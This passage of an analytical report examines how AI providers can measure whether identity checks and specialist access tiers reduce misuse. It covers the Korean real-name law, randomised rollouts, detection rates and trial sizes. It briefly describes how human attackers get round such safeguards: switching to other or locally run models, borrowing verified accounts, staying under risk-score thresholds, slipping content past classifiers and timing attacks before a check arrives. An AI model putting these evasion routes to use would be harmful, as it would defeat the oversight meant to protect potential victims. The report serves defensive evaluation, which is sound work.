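The six-month figures are another case where a rate can mislead. The share of posts with swear words fell from 5.6% to 3.3%, but the number of such posts rose from about 1,000 a month to 1,350 because people were posting more than twice as much. Cho and Kim think political controversies affected the volume of posts more than the law did.

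They also tried to find out whether individual users had changed their behavior. Of 199 users who swore on the nickname site in the month before the law, 32% swore again in the month after, compared with 30% of a similar group a year earlier. So people who had sworn were no less likely to do so again, although they may have sworn less often.

A regression in the same study is unreliable evidence that occasional posters stopped swearing while heavy posters became more likely to continue. The equation compares each group of users in 2007 with the average user in 2006, but people who post once a month are less likely to swear again in any year because they write less.

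Some people may have left the nickname site after the law. Of those who had posted there in the month before it, 31% posted again in the month after, compared with 37% a year earlier. On the real-name site, the figure rose from 43% to 54%. The study has no data on whether anyone moved to the smaller sites that were exempt.

For AI providers, the Korean law is better evidence about the effect of being traceable than about the effect of being asked for identification, because most large Korean sites already verified people at sign-up and existing members had nothing new to do. The benefits may also have been small. Poynter (2012) reports that the country's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, and that South Korea dropped the policy soon afterwards. Meanwhile, hackers had attacked Korean sites, presumably to steal the identities they held, which could be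 used to pass identity checks elsewhere.

### Switching between AI models

People who misuse AI may not need to switch models, because some already use several. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published by the security firm CrowdStrike in October 2026, describes a campaign against South Korean financial institutions. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the unidentified attacker mainly used a DeepSeek model, along with GLM and Grok models and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Four companies make these products, and none of them could have seen everything the attacker did with AI. Deepwatch, another security firm, describes a separate group that combined a DeepSeek model with Claude Code.

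Open-weight models are harder still to track, because anyone can download one and running it on their own computer leaves no record with any provider. The security firm Genians found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had used and experimented with locally run language models. *THE OFFLINE TURN*, a commentary on that finding by cyberwarrior76, argues that this puts the group's AI use beyond the reach of account bans and usage logs. That is true of its local use, but Genians also found signs that the group used Cursor, a commercial coding tool, so it had probably not moved all its AI use offline.

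These reports show that attackers have alternatives, including ones that no identity check can reach. They don't show whether a ban or a check pushed anyone towards those alternatives, or how many people give up instead. Investigators could find only active attackers, so a person who abandoned the idea after meeting an identity prompt would not appear in any such report.

The adult-website studies measured displacement properly, but their percentages probably don't apply to AI models. Free video sites are close substitutes, whereas AI models differ in what they can do. Displacement is likely to be high for tasks that almost any model can manage, such as writing a convincing scam email, and lower for tasks that only the most capable models can do. A check on a provider's strongest model should therefore prevent more harm for each user who leaves than the same check on an ordinary model, until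 other developers match the stronger one.

Evading an identity check on an AI model also takes more than a VPN, which was enough to get around Pornhub's block because it changes where a person appears to be. The identity check requires a document, so the person has to forge one, steal one or find someone willing to help.

### When one person's access changes another's harm

A user who can't pass a check may borrow a colleague's account or ask a verified user to run the request. Statisticians call this interference, meaning one person's treatment affects another's outcome. It differs from displaced harm, in which the same person does harm by another route, but one check can cause both.

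Every method described so far gives each person one outcome under the old policy and one under the new. With interference, what a person does can also depend on who else has access. Even if access were just yes or no, there would be more than a million ways to assign it among 20 people, and each person could in principle behave differently under each one.

Suppose that in the larger invented example, 500 of the malicious leavers each persuade verified defenders to run two harmful sessions a month for them. The log then contains 7,000 harmful sessions instead of 6,000, with the extra 1,000 under defenders' accounts. A provider using the usual split would still count all 3,000 leavers as a reduction of 6,000 sessions, and would attribute the extra 1,000 to worse behaviour by defenders. It might then wrongly conclude that relaxed safeguards had corrupted them.

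Interference can also bias a randomised trial. In another invented case, a provider divides its users into two equal groups and requires an identity check in only one. Without the check, each group would run 5,000 harmful sessions a month. The check shuts out people who would have run 2,000 of those sessions, but they still run 800 of them through borrowed accounts in the other group.

| Group (invented) | Without the trial | During the trial |
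|---|---|---|
| Faces the check | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Does not face the check | 5,000 | 5,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,800 |

Comparing the groups suggests that the check prevents 2,800 sessions in a group of this size, but the total fell by only 1,200. The 1,200 figure is not a good forecast for a full rollout either, because there would then be no unchecked accounts to borrow.

Studies of rival platforms have the same weakness. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares China's two most popular investment forums, which introduced real-name verification at different times. It finds that information quality improved on the forum that verified its users first, relative to the other. But if some of the worst posters moved to the rival forum, the comparison would count their move twice, as an improvement on one forum and a decline on the other.

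How far interference spreads depends on who deals with whom. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) reviews a Facebook experiment that showed users messages encouraging them to vote. Messages with a social element raised turnout among people who saw them and appeared to affect their close friends, but not distant ones. Borrowed access to an AI model probably follows close ties too, if only because lending an account to a stranger is risky. A market in stolen accounts would be an exception.

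Some estimands survive interference better than others.

| Estimand | With interference |
|---|---|
| Change in total harm if everyone faces the policy | Still well defined, because it compares two whole populations |
| Participation and behaviour effects | Still add up to the total, but a leaver's harm can reappear as someone else's behaviour |
| Marginal harm rate | Overstates the harm prevented if other people act for the leavers |
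| Deng's marginality-weighted effect | Mixes a type's own response to the policy with its response to other people's access |
| Effect on always-users | Depends on who else has access, so comparing two groups within one service may not recover it |

### Direct and spillover effects per induced participant

Trinh's *Endogenous Selection and Spillovers* (2026) extends the policy-relevant treatment effect to allow for interference. For a policy that increases participation, the method divides the policy's total effect by the number of people who take part only because of it (the induced participants), then splits the result into two parts.

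Let d1 be a person's own participation under the new policy. Let e0 and e1 be the person's exposure under the old and new policies, which in Trinh's model is a weighted share of neighbours who take part. Y is the outcome, written as a function of participation and exposure. Then:

- direct effect = average of Y(1, e0) − Y(0, e0) among induced participants
- spillover effect = average of Y(d1, e1) − Y(d1, e0) among everyone, divided by the share of people induced
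- total effect = direct effect + spillover effect

The direct effect is what induced participants do because they now take part, with other people's participation held at its old level. The spillover effect is everything that changes because other people now take part.

An access tier could increase attacks by the people who use it while reducing attacks overall. Suppose a tier leads 400 security professionals to join. They carry out 8 more successful attacks a month than they otherwise would have, and people who borrow their access carry out another 12. But the professionals also fix flaws that outsiders would have used in 30 successful attacks.

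| Part of the effect (invented) | Change in successful attacks per month | Per induced participant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | +8 | +0.020 |
| Spillover | +12 − 30 = −18 | −0.045 |
| Total | −10 | −0.025 |

A study of only the new members would conclude that the tier increased harm, even though it prevented ten attacks a month. The provider could not learn this from its log, because the 30 prevented attacks might have involved another company's model or no AI at all.

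Trinh simulated analyses that ignore existing spillovers. In one case where few neighbours took part, the model's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 10% of the time with 500 people and never with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around a wrong estimate. The same model did well where about half the neighbours took part, so a successful check in one setting would give little reassurance about another.

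Trinh applies the method to Opportunity Zones, a US programme that gives tax breaks for investment in poorer areas. California had chosen 727 of its 3,699 eligible districts. Being chosen raised growth in a district's number of homes by about 4.5 percentage points over five years. Having neighbours that were also chosen added another 1.4 points, but districts that were not chosen gained little from their neighbours. In simulated expansions of the programme, each added district benefited less than the one before, and the effect of a district's own selection eventually turned negative. The results assume that having a state representative from the governor's party makes a district more likely to be chosen but doesn't affect its housing growth in any other way. Governors may well favour such districts in other ways too.

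An AI provider would find several of Trinh's conditions hard to meet. The method requires knowing who affects whom, which is easier to establish for districts with borders than for people who lend each other accounts and have every reason to hide it. Like Deng's estimator and Lee's bounds, the method also requires the policy to move participation in only one direction, which access tiers usually don't do.

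The split also misses displaced harm unless Y includes harm through every model. If Y counts only harm through one provider's model, an intruder who switches to a rival looks the same as one who gave up. To measure the broader Y, the provider needs data from outside its own service.

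## Rollout designs that can identify the effect

A provider has an advantage over economists who study payroll taxes or abortion laws, because it decides who is subject to a new rule and when. If it randomizes the order in which users face an identity check, those who face it first and those who face it later will be alike on average, even in intentions that the logs don't record. Any difference in harm between the two groups beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the check.

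### Counting harm over everyone assigned

Suppose a provider lists its registered accounts, including dormant ones, before it announces an identity check. It requires the check from a random half of them in January and from the other half in April, and compares the two halves between those dates. It should divide the harm from each half by the number of accounts assigned to that half, including those that have stopped using the model, which count as zero harm. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis.

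In the hypothetical trial with 100,000 people in each group, 500 people misused the model without the check and 320 did with it. This 36% reduction needs no correction for selection bias. The difference of 180 has a margin of error of about 56, so the check prevented between about 124 and 236 people per 100,000 from misusing the model.

If the policy also relaxes the safeguards, comparing two groups measures only the combined effect. Adding a third group, which gets the check but keeps the existing safeguards, separates the two effects without the provider having to relax safeguards for anyone unchecked. In the larger invented example, suppose again that the check affects only participation and the safeguards affect only behaviour. Per million eligible people, a group with neither change would produce 10,000 harmful sessions a month, a group with only the check 4,000, and a group with both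 changes 6,000. The check therefore removes 6,000 sessions, and relaxing the safeguards then adds 2,000.

Even a perfectly run trial covers only people the provider can list and assign to a group. The provider could assign visitors to its sign-up page by device, but someone who reads about the check in the news and never visits would be in neither group. People who leave are recorded as zero misuse, which is accurate only for this provider's models, so the trial doesn't measure harm displaced elsewhere.

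People in the checked group may borrow accounts from the unchecked group, which makes the check look more effective than it is. A provider can reduce this by assigning whole organisations, or clusters of linked accounts, so that most lending happens within a group. This reduces precision because colleagues tend to behave alike. With 10 users per organisation and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, the trial needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many people as one that assigns individuals. The provider could measure borrowing by checking 20% of users in some randomly chosen countries and 80% in others. If the average unchecked account causes more harm in the 80% countries, people are probably borrowing unchecked accounts.

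### Staggered starting dates

A provider that wants to check everyone eventually can randomly divide its users into batches and start checking one batch each month. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, work out how to get the most precise estimate from such a rollout. Their method assumes that the timing is random and that people don't change their behaviour before their own start date. Random timing is a stronger assumption than most studies of staggered policies make, but a provider can guarantee it by assigning start dates with a random number generator.

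Their method uses the months before the check to correct for chance differences between the batches:

estimated effect = difference after the start − β × difference before the start

Suppose the group due to face the check in the invented trial had 520 misusers in the month before, and the other group had 480. Ignoring this difference of 40 (β = 0) gives an effect of −180. Subtracting all of it (β = 1), as the common difference-in-differences method does, gives −220. Both methods are right on average over many trials, so the choice affects only how much the estimate varies by chance. If misuse varies by a similar amount in the two periods, the best β is roughly the correlation between a person's misuse in one period and the other. With a correlation of 0.3, the best estimate is −192. Subtracting the full difference is noisier than ignoring it whenever the correlation is below 0.5, and a correlation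 that low seems likely because misuse is sporadic.

Roth and Sant'Anna apply this to a Chicago programme that trained police officers in fair procedure at randomly chosen times. The original study found large falls in complaints and use of force. Roth and Sant'Anna found a statistical error that had inflated those results and corrected it with the original researchers. The corrected analysis could not rule out a 33% fall in complaints, while the more efficient method ruled out any fall larger than 13%. The more efficient method's standard errors were between 1.4 and 8.4 times smaller, and it found no significant effect on complaints and a borderline one on force. Random timing doesn't protect a study from mistakes in the analysis, so a provider should let someone else recompute its results.

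This design is most likely to fail because users anticipate the check. A malicious user who knows that the check arrives in March can finish an attack in February, which raises harm in the comparison group. The provider can keep the batch dates private, but it can't stop users from sharing what they know about them. The comparison also ends when the last batch starts. If that happens after three months, the trial can't show whether intruders have learned to pass the check by the sixth month. Delaying the check for one small batch until much later would extend the comparison.

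### Review queues

Anthropic's backlog of Red Team applications would allow a fair comparison between applicants who have access and those still waiting only if Anthropic reviewed applications in random order. Anthropic tells applicants that evidence it can check independently, such as a listing in a public registry, speeds up the review, so those who get access first are probably better documented.

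Comparing people who get an offer with those who don't can be biased even when the waiting list is in random order. *Estimating the effect of treatments allocated by randomized waiting lists* (de Chaisemartin and Behaghel, 2015) gives an example with five applicants, one of whom would decline an offer, and three places. The organiser ranks the applicants at random and makes offers until three people accept. On average, 85% of those who get an offer would accept one, compared with 80% of those who never get one. The imbalance arises because the offers stop at an acceptance, so the last person to get an offer always accepts.

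If legitimate testers decline more often than fraudsters, perhaps because they dislike the background checks, that small imbalance would make the tier look more dangerous than it is. De Chaisemartin and Behaghel correct this bias by weighting each person who accepts an offer by 1 − 1/S, where S is the number of places, so each counts as two-thirds of a person in this example. Comparing people by whether they got a first-round offer also works but is less precise. The bias nearly disappears in a single long queue, but it matters if a provider runs many short ones, for example one per country. Of the 43 articles they found that used random waiting lists, 22 made the biased comparison.

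A queue measures how relaxed safeguards change applicants' behaviour, but not whom the application process deters, because those people never join the queue. Anthropic also gives waiting applicants Defense Access if they qualify, so a comparison of admitted and waiting applicants would often be between two tiers rather than between a tier and ordinary access.

### Eligibility cut-offs

A regression discontinuity design compares people just above the threshold where a rule starts to apply with people just below it, who should be nearly alike. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied this design to 412 million Facebook comments. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one, with a warning to the author.

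Users whose comments were deleted broke the rules less afterwards, and this improvement lasted. They also posted less, but only at first. Hiding comments had little effect. The threshold was fuzzy because users could report a comment that scored below it and other systems could exempt one that scored above it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore scale the difference in later behaviour by how much the chance of deletion rises at the threshold.

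An AI provider could do the same by requiring identification from accounts above some risk score. The comparison assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold and that users can't choose which side they fall on. But the same score might also trigger a warning, and a careful attacker who knows roughly what raises the score can stay below the threshold. The result also applies only near the threshold, and the most dangerous accounts may be far above it. The Facebook study measured rule-breaking by counting later moderation actions, so a user who learned to get threats past the classifier would have been counted as reformed. A provider should instead measure misuse through independent review.

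Anthropic already has at least one sharp cutoff. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, and meet several other conditions, to qualify for Red Team Access. Firms that are 11 and 13 months old are probably similar enough to compare. But there can't be many firms that close to the cutoff, an honest firm can wait until it qualifies, and a fraudster can buy an older company.

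### Difference-in-differences

If a provider has already introduced a check in some countries without randomising, it can compare the change in harm there with the change elsewhere. This assumes that harm would have followed parallel trends in both groups of countries without the check. The assumption fails if the provider chose those countries because misuse was rising there.

Difference-in-differences also fails when the mix of users changes, which is what an access policy is supposed to cause. Sant'Anna and Xu show that a widely used version of the method can then give the wrong answer even if the analyst models both outcomes and group membership correctly. According to *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024), a standard method for staggered policies also requires a stable mix when researchers observe different people in each period. A provider can avoid the problem by following a fixed list of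 accounts from before the announcement and counting zero for those that stop. New accounts then need a separate comparison.

*The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) studied 136 wikis that suddenly began to require contributors to log in. It found that the rule deterred a large share of low-quality contributions, but that the vast majority of the deterred contributions were of higher quality. Measuring only vandalism would have made the rule look successful because it would have missed the loss of these better contributions.

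Some of the lost work came from people who already had accounts, for whom the requirement added no new step. The Community Data Science Collective's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, a short summary of the study, suggests that contributions from people without accounts had been prompting them to edit. An analyst who used existing members as the comparison group would therefore have underestimated the loss. Sign-ups are also a poor measure of the effect, since in a Wikipedia experiment described in *Value of IP Editing*, asking people to register before editing tripled new registrations while overall productivity fell by 25%.

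### Requirements that change only the cost of access

Making a model harder or easier to access, without changing the model itself, would isolate the effect of who has access, as differences in insurance premiums did at Alcoa. OpenAI and Anthropic have each introduced or scheduled a security requirement that seems to make this kind of change.

OpenAI requires individual members of its cyber programme to use a physical security key, but the published deadline has changed. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), from 30 April, set a deadline of 1 June for members with access to its most permissive models and still allowed passkeys stored in software. By July the rule required a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. An August help page from OpenAI gave the same date, and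 the key maker Yubico (2026) announced on 1 September that the requirement was in force. But the November version of OpenAI's programme overview gives existing members until 1 October to comply and keep their access.

OpenAI appears to have started the rule on 1 September and given existing members another month, so a study of who left should use 1 October as the deadline. Members had known since April that a rule like this was coming, so an analyst should treat 30 April to 1 October as a transition period and use the date each account complied or lost access.

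Besides adding the price of a key, the rule requires a setting that, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, disables passwords and email recovery, shortens login sessions and excludes conversations from training. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good, and would look the same in the log as someone who chose to leave. The exclusion from training might make some users more willing to share sensitive code.

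Requiring physical keys also shuts out people who use stolen passwords. If an intruder has been using a penetration tester's account, the new rule removes the intruder while the tester stays. This is a participation effect because a person has left, but account-level data make it look as if the tester's behaviour improved.

Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT with standard access, which helps the analyst because OpenAI can see what they do next. But the model then treats them differently from before, so "participation" has to mean having relaxed safeguards if the rule is to change only how hard it is to get access.

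Other things changed in the same weeks. OpenAI tightened restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions, according to the FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. On 3 September, it made access easier for defenders by committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. The models also changed, and by late November OpenAI's list showed reduced refusals for Daybreak Blue on GPT-6 Sol but generally not on the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models. Comparing August with November would combine the effects of all these changes.

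OpenAI could test how serious the problem is by looking at members who had registered a hardware key well before the deadline, since the deadline required nothing new of them. If harm changed as much among these members at the deadline as among everyone else, something other than the key requirement caused the change.

Two incidental events in the rollout come closer to changing only how hard it is to get access. OpenAI first offered discounted keys in the US, the UK and the European Economic Area, and Yubico extended the offer to ten more countries, including Japan and Mexico, on 1 September. But the discount helps only modestly because any compatible key works, and it began on the same day as the rule. OpenAI also removed access from some Daybreak Blue members after a technical error in its verification process and asked them to reapply. If the error affected members at random, their outcomes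 show the effect of extra paperwork. But the error may not have been random, since a fault in verification could have mostly let through people who should have failed. OpenAI also reviewed these members under its current rules, so those who did not regain access include people it rejected as well as people who gave up.

A better design would send free keys to a random half of members. Suppose there are 10,000 members in each half.

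| Group (invented) | Keep relaxed access | Harmful sessions per month, all members assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Free key | 9,000 | 130 |
| Must buy a key | 8,000 | 100 |

The free keys keep 1,000 more members in the programme, and relaxed access for those members adds 30 harmful sessions, or 0.03 per member. But chance alone could move the difference by about 30 sessions, so the true figure could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.06. OpenAI's actual programme has thousands of members, not tens of thousands, so an estimate from it would be even less precise.

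Anthropic's stricter sign-in rules for Defense Access take effect on 15 December 2026. Members of Red Team Access and Specialized Access could serve as a comparison group, because both programs already require phishing-resistant login and, in Claude Console (Anthropic's developer platform), disabled access keys. They are a poor match, though, because they do offensive work and their numbers depend on how fast Anthropic clears its backlog. Anthropic has also been urging Defense members to switch early, and the change, like OpenAI's rule, shuts out people with stolen credentials.

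So neither requirement isolates participation, though both come closer than the launch of a new tier. Anthropic could get better evidence by labelling a random sample of sessions before 15 December and by giving a random half of Defense organizations a few extra weeks to comply.

### Measuring detection in each group

Random assignment makes the people in the two groups comparable, but monitoring may detect a larger or smaller share of misuse when the provider knows a user's identity. The provider therefore has to measure the detection rate in each group.

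One way is blind review, in which reviewers judge randomly sampled sessions from both groups, shuffled together, without knowing which group each came from. An exploit in the model's reply may by itself reveal the tier, so reviewers should judge each request before they see the reply.

Misuse is rare, so samples of usage contain few cases. Providers can avoid this problem with seeded test cases. Testers run the same scripted misuse through accounts in both groups, and the provider counts how many of those accounts its monitoring catches. The staff who handle flags shouldn't know which accounts are tests, and the analyst has to remove those accounts from the results.

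Suppose testers run 200 such accounts in each group of the invented trial, and monitoring raises no false alarms.

| Per 100,000 people assigned (invented) | No check | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers in the log | 400 | 192 |
| Share of test accounts caught | 80% | 60% |
| Estimated true misusers | 500 | 320 |

The fall in the log is 52%, and the correction reduces it to the true 36%. The correction also adds uncertainty, because 200 test accounts can only estimate detection. Allowing for that, the fall is between 20% and 49%.

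Running identical scripts on test accounts can reveal changes in monitoring, but not in the attackers. If the misusers who pass an identity check are unusually good at hiding, monitoring will catch a smaller share of them than of the test accounts, and the corrected figure will still make the policy look more effective than it is. Only blind review of real sessions can reveal this, so a provider needs both scripted tests and blind review.

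### How many people a trial needs

Rare harms require very large trials. If r0 and r1 are the misuse rates among everyone assigned without and with the check, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r0(1 − r0) + r1(1 − r1)] / (r0 − r1)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

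| Misuse rate without → with the check | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% → 4% | 6,700 |
| 0.5% → 0.4% | 70,000 |
| 0.5% → 0.45% | 297,000 |
| 0.05% → 0.04% | 705,000 |

If misuse is ten times rarer, a trial needs about ten times as many people to detect the same percentage fall. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Weak monitoring also increases the number required, even when it is equally weak in both groups. If monitoring catches only half of misusers, detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.4% takes about 141,000 people per group instead of 70,000.

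A provider can enroll this many accounts to test a check on ordinary users of a popular model, but not to test a specialist access tier. It could instead study people who are more likely to misuse the model, such as those whose accounts were previously flagged. If 40% of flagged accounts go on to misuse the model, detecting a fall to 30% takes only about 350 accounts per group. The result would apply only to flagged accounts, but those may be the accounts the provider most wants to know about.

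Some harms are so rare that nobody has observed a case, but the rule of three can still put an upper limit on their rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so rates above 3/n are unlikely. With no known misuse among 2,000 members, the rate could still be as high as 0.15%. If monitoring catches 60% of cases, the limit rises to 3 / (2,000 × 0.6), or 0.25%. In a group of 25, the largest that Anthropic allows one organization at its top tier, the rate could be about 11% even with no known misuse.

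### Leaving a comparison group unchecked

Experiments on moderation are difficult, according to Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, because content from unmoderated users may hurt other people and malicious users could exploit the randomisation. Both problems also apply to identity checks. An unchecked user might break into the computers of people who never agreed to take part in a trial. In the invented trial, leaving 100,000 people unchecked adds 180 misusers while the trial lasts.

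A randomized rollout leaves some users unchecked for a while, as everyone was before the policy began. If a provider can process only so many documents a week, some people have to wait anyway, and choosing them at random adds no delay. The check also harms some people, such as a developer who loses access because she has no acceptable document. Without a trial, a provider might keep an ineffective check for years, or drop one that works because the misuse rate went up.

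The strength of these arguments depends on what an unchecked person could do. A short random delay seems defensible for an identity check on a general-purpose model that keeps its other safeguards, but not for a model that will help attack power grids, where one extra misuser could cause more damage than the trial could justify. The provider of such a model should either check everyone and compare two kinds of check, or rely on a cut-off.

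The provider can also limit the harm from a trial by leaving 10% of people unchecked instead of half. Detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.4% then takes about 425,000 people in total, up from 140,000, but only about 42,000 of them go unchecked, down from 70,000. The provider can set a rule in advance for stopping early if the check clearly works. It should also assign linked accounts to the same group, so that a malicious user can't keep opening accounts until one lands in the unchecked group.

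### What a provider should report

Outsiders currently have little evidence about how well safeguards against misuse work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed companies' published plans for managing severe risks and scored no company above 50% on these safeguards. None gave proof that its safeguards met its own thresholds. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described any outside verification of their safeguards, and both made it optional.

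A provider that ran the invented trial could report the following without publishing a single conversation.

| What to report | Invented trial |
|---|---|
| How it assigned people, and how many | At random, 100,000 per group |
| Active users, without → with the check | 50,000 → 40,000 |
| Harmless active users lost | 9,820 |
| Misusers in the log | 400 → 192 |
| Detection rate in each group, and how it was measured | 80% → 60%, from 200 test accounts per group |
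| Estimated misusers among everyone assigned | 500 → 320, a fall of 36% (20% to 49%) |
| Upper limit for severe harms never observed with the check | 5 per 100,000 people, at 60% detection |
| Share of sessions it retained in each group | 100% in both |
| Changes to models, classifiers and rules during the trial | None |
| Evidence on harm through other models | None collected |

The provider should publish its definition of misuse and its planned analysis before the trial starts, so that it can't later choose whichever definition makes the policy look best. An outside auditor with access to the assignment list and the reviewers' labels could then recompute every figure in the table.
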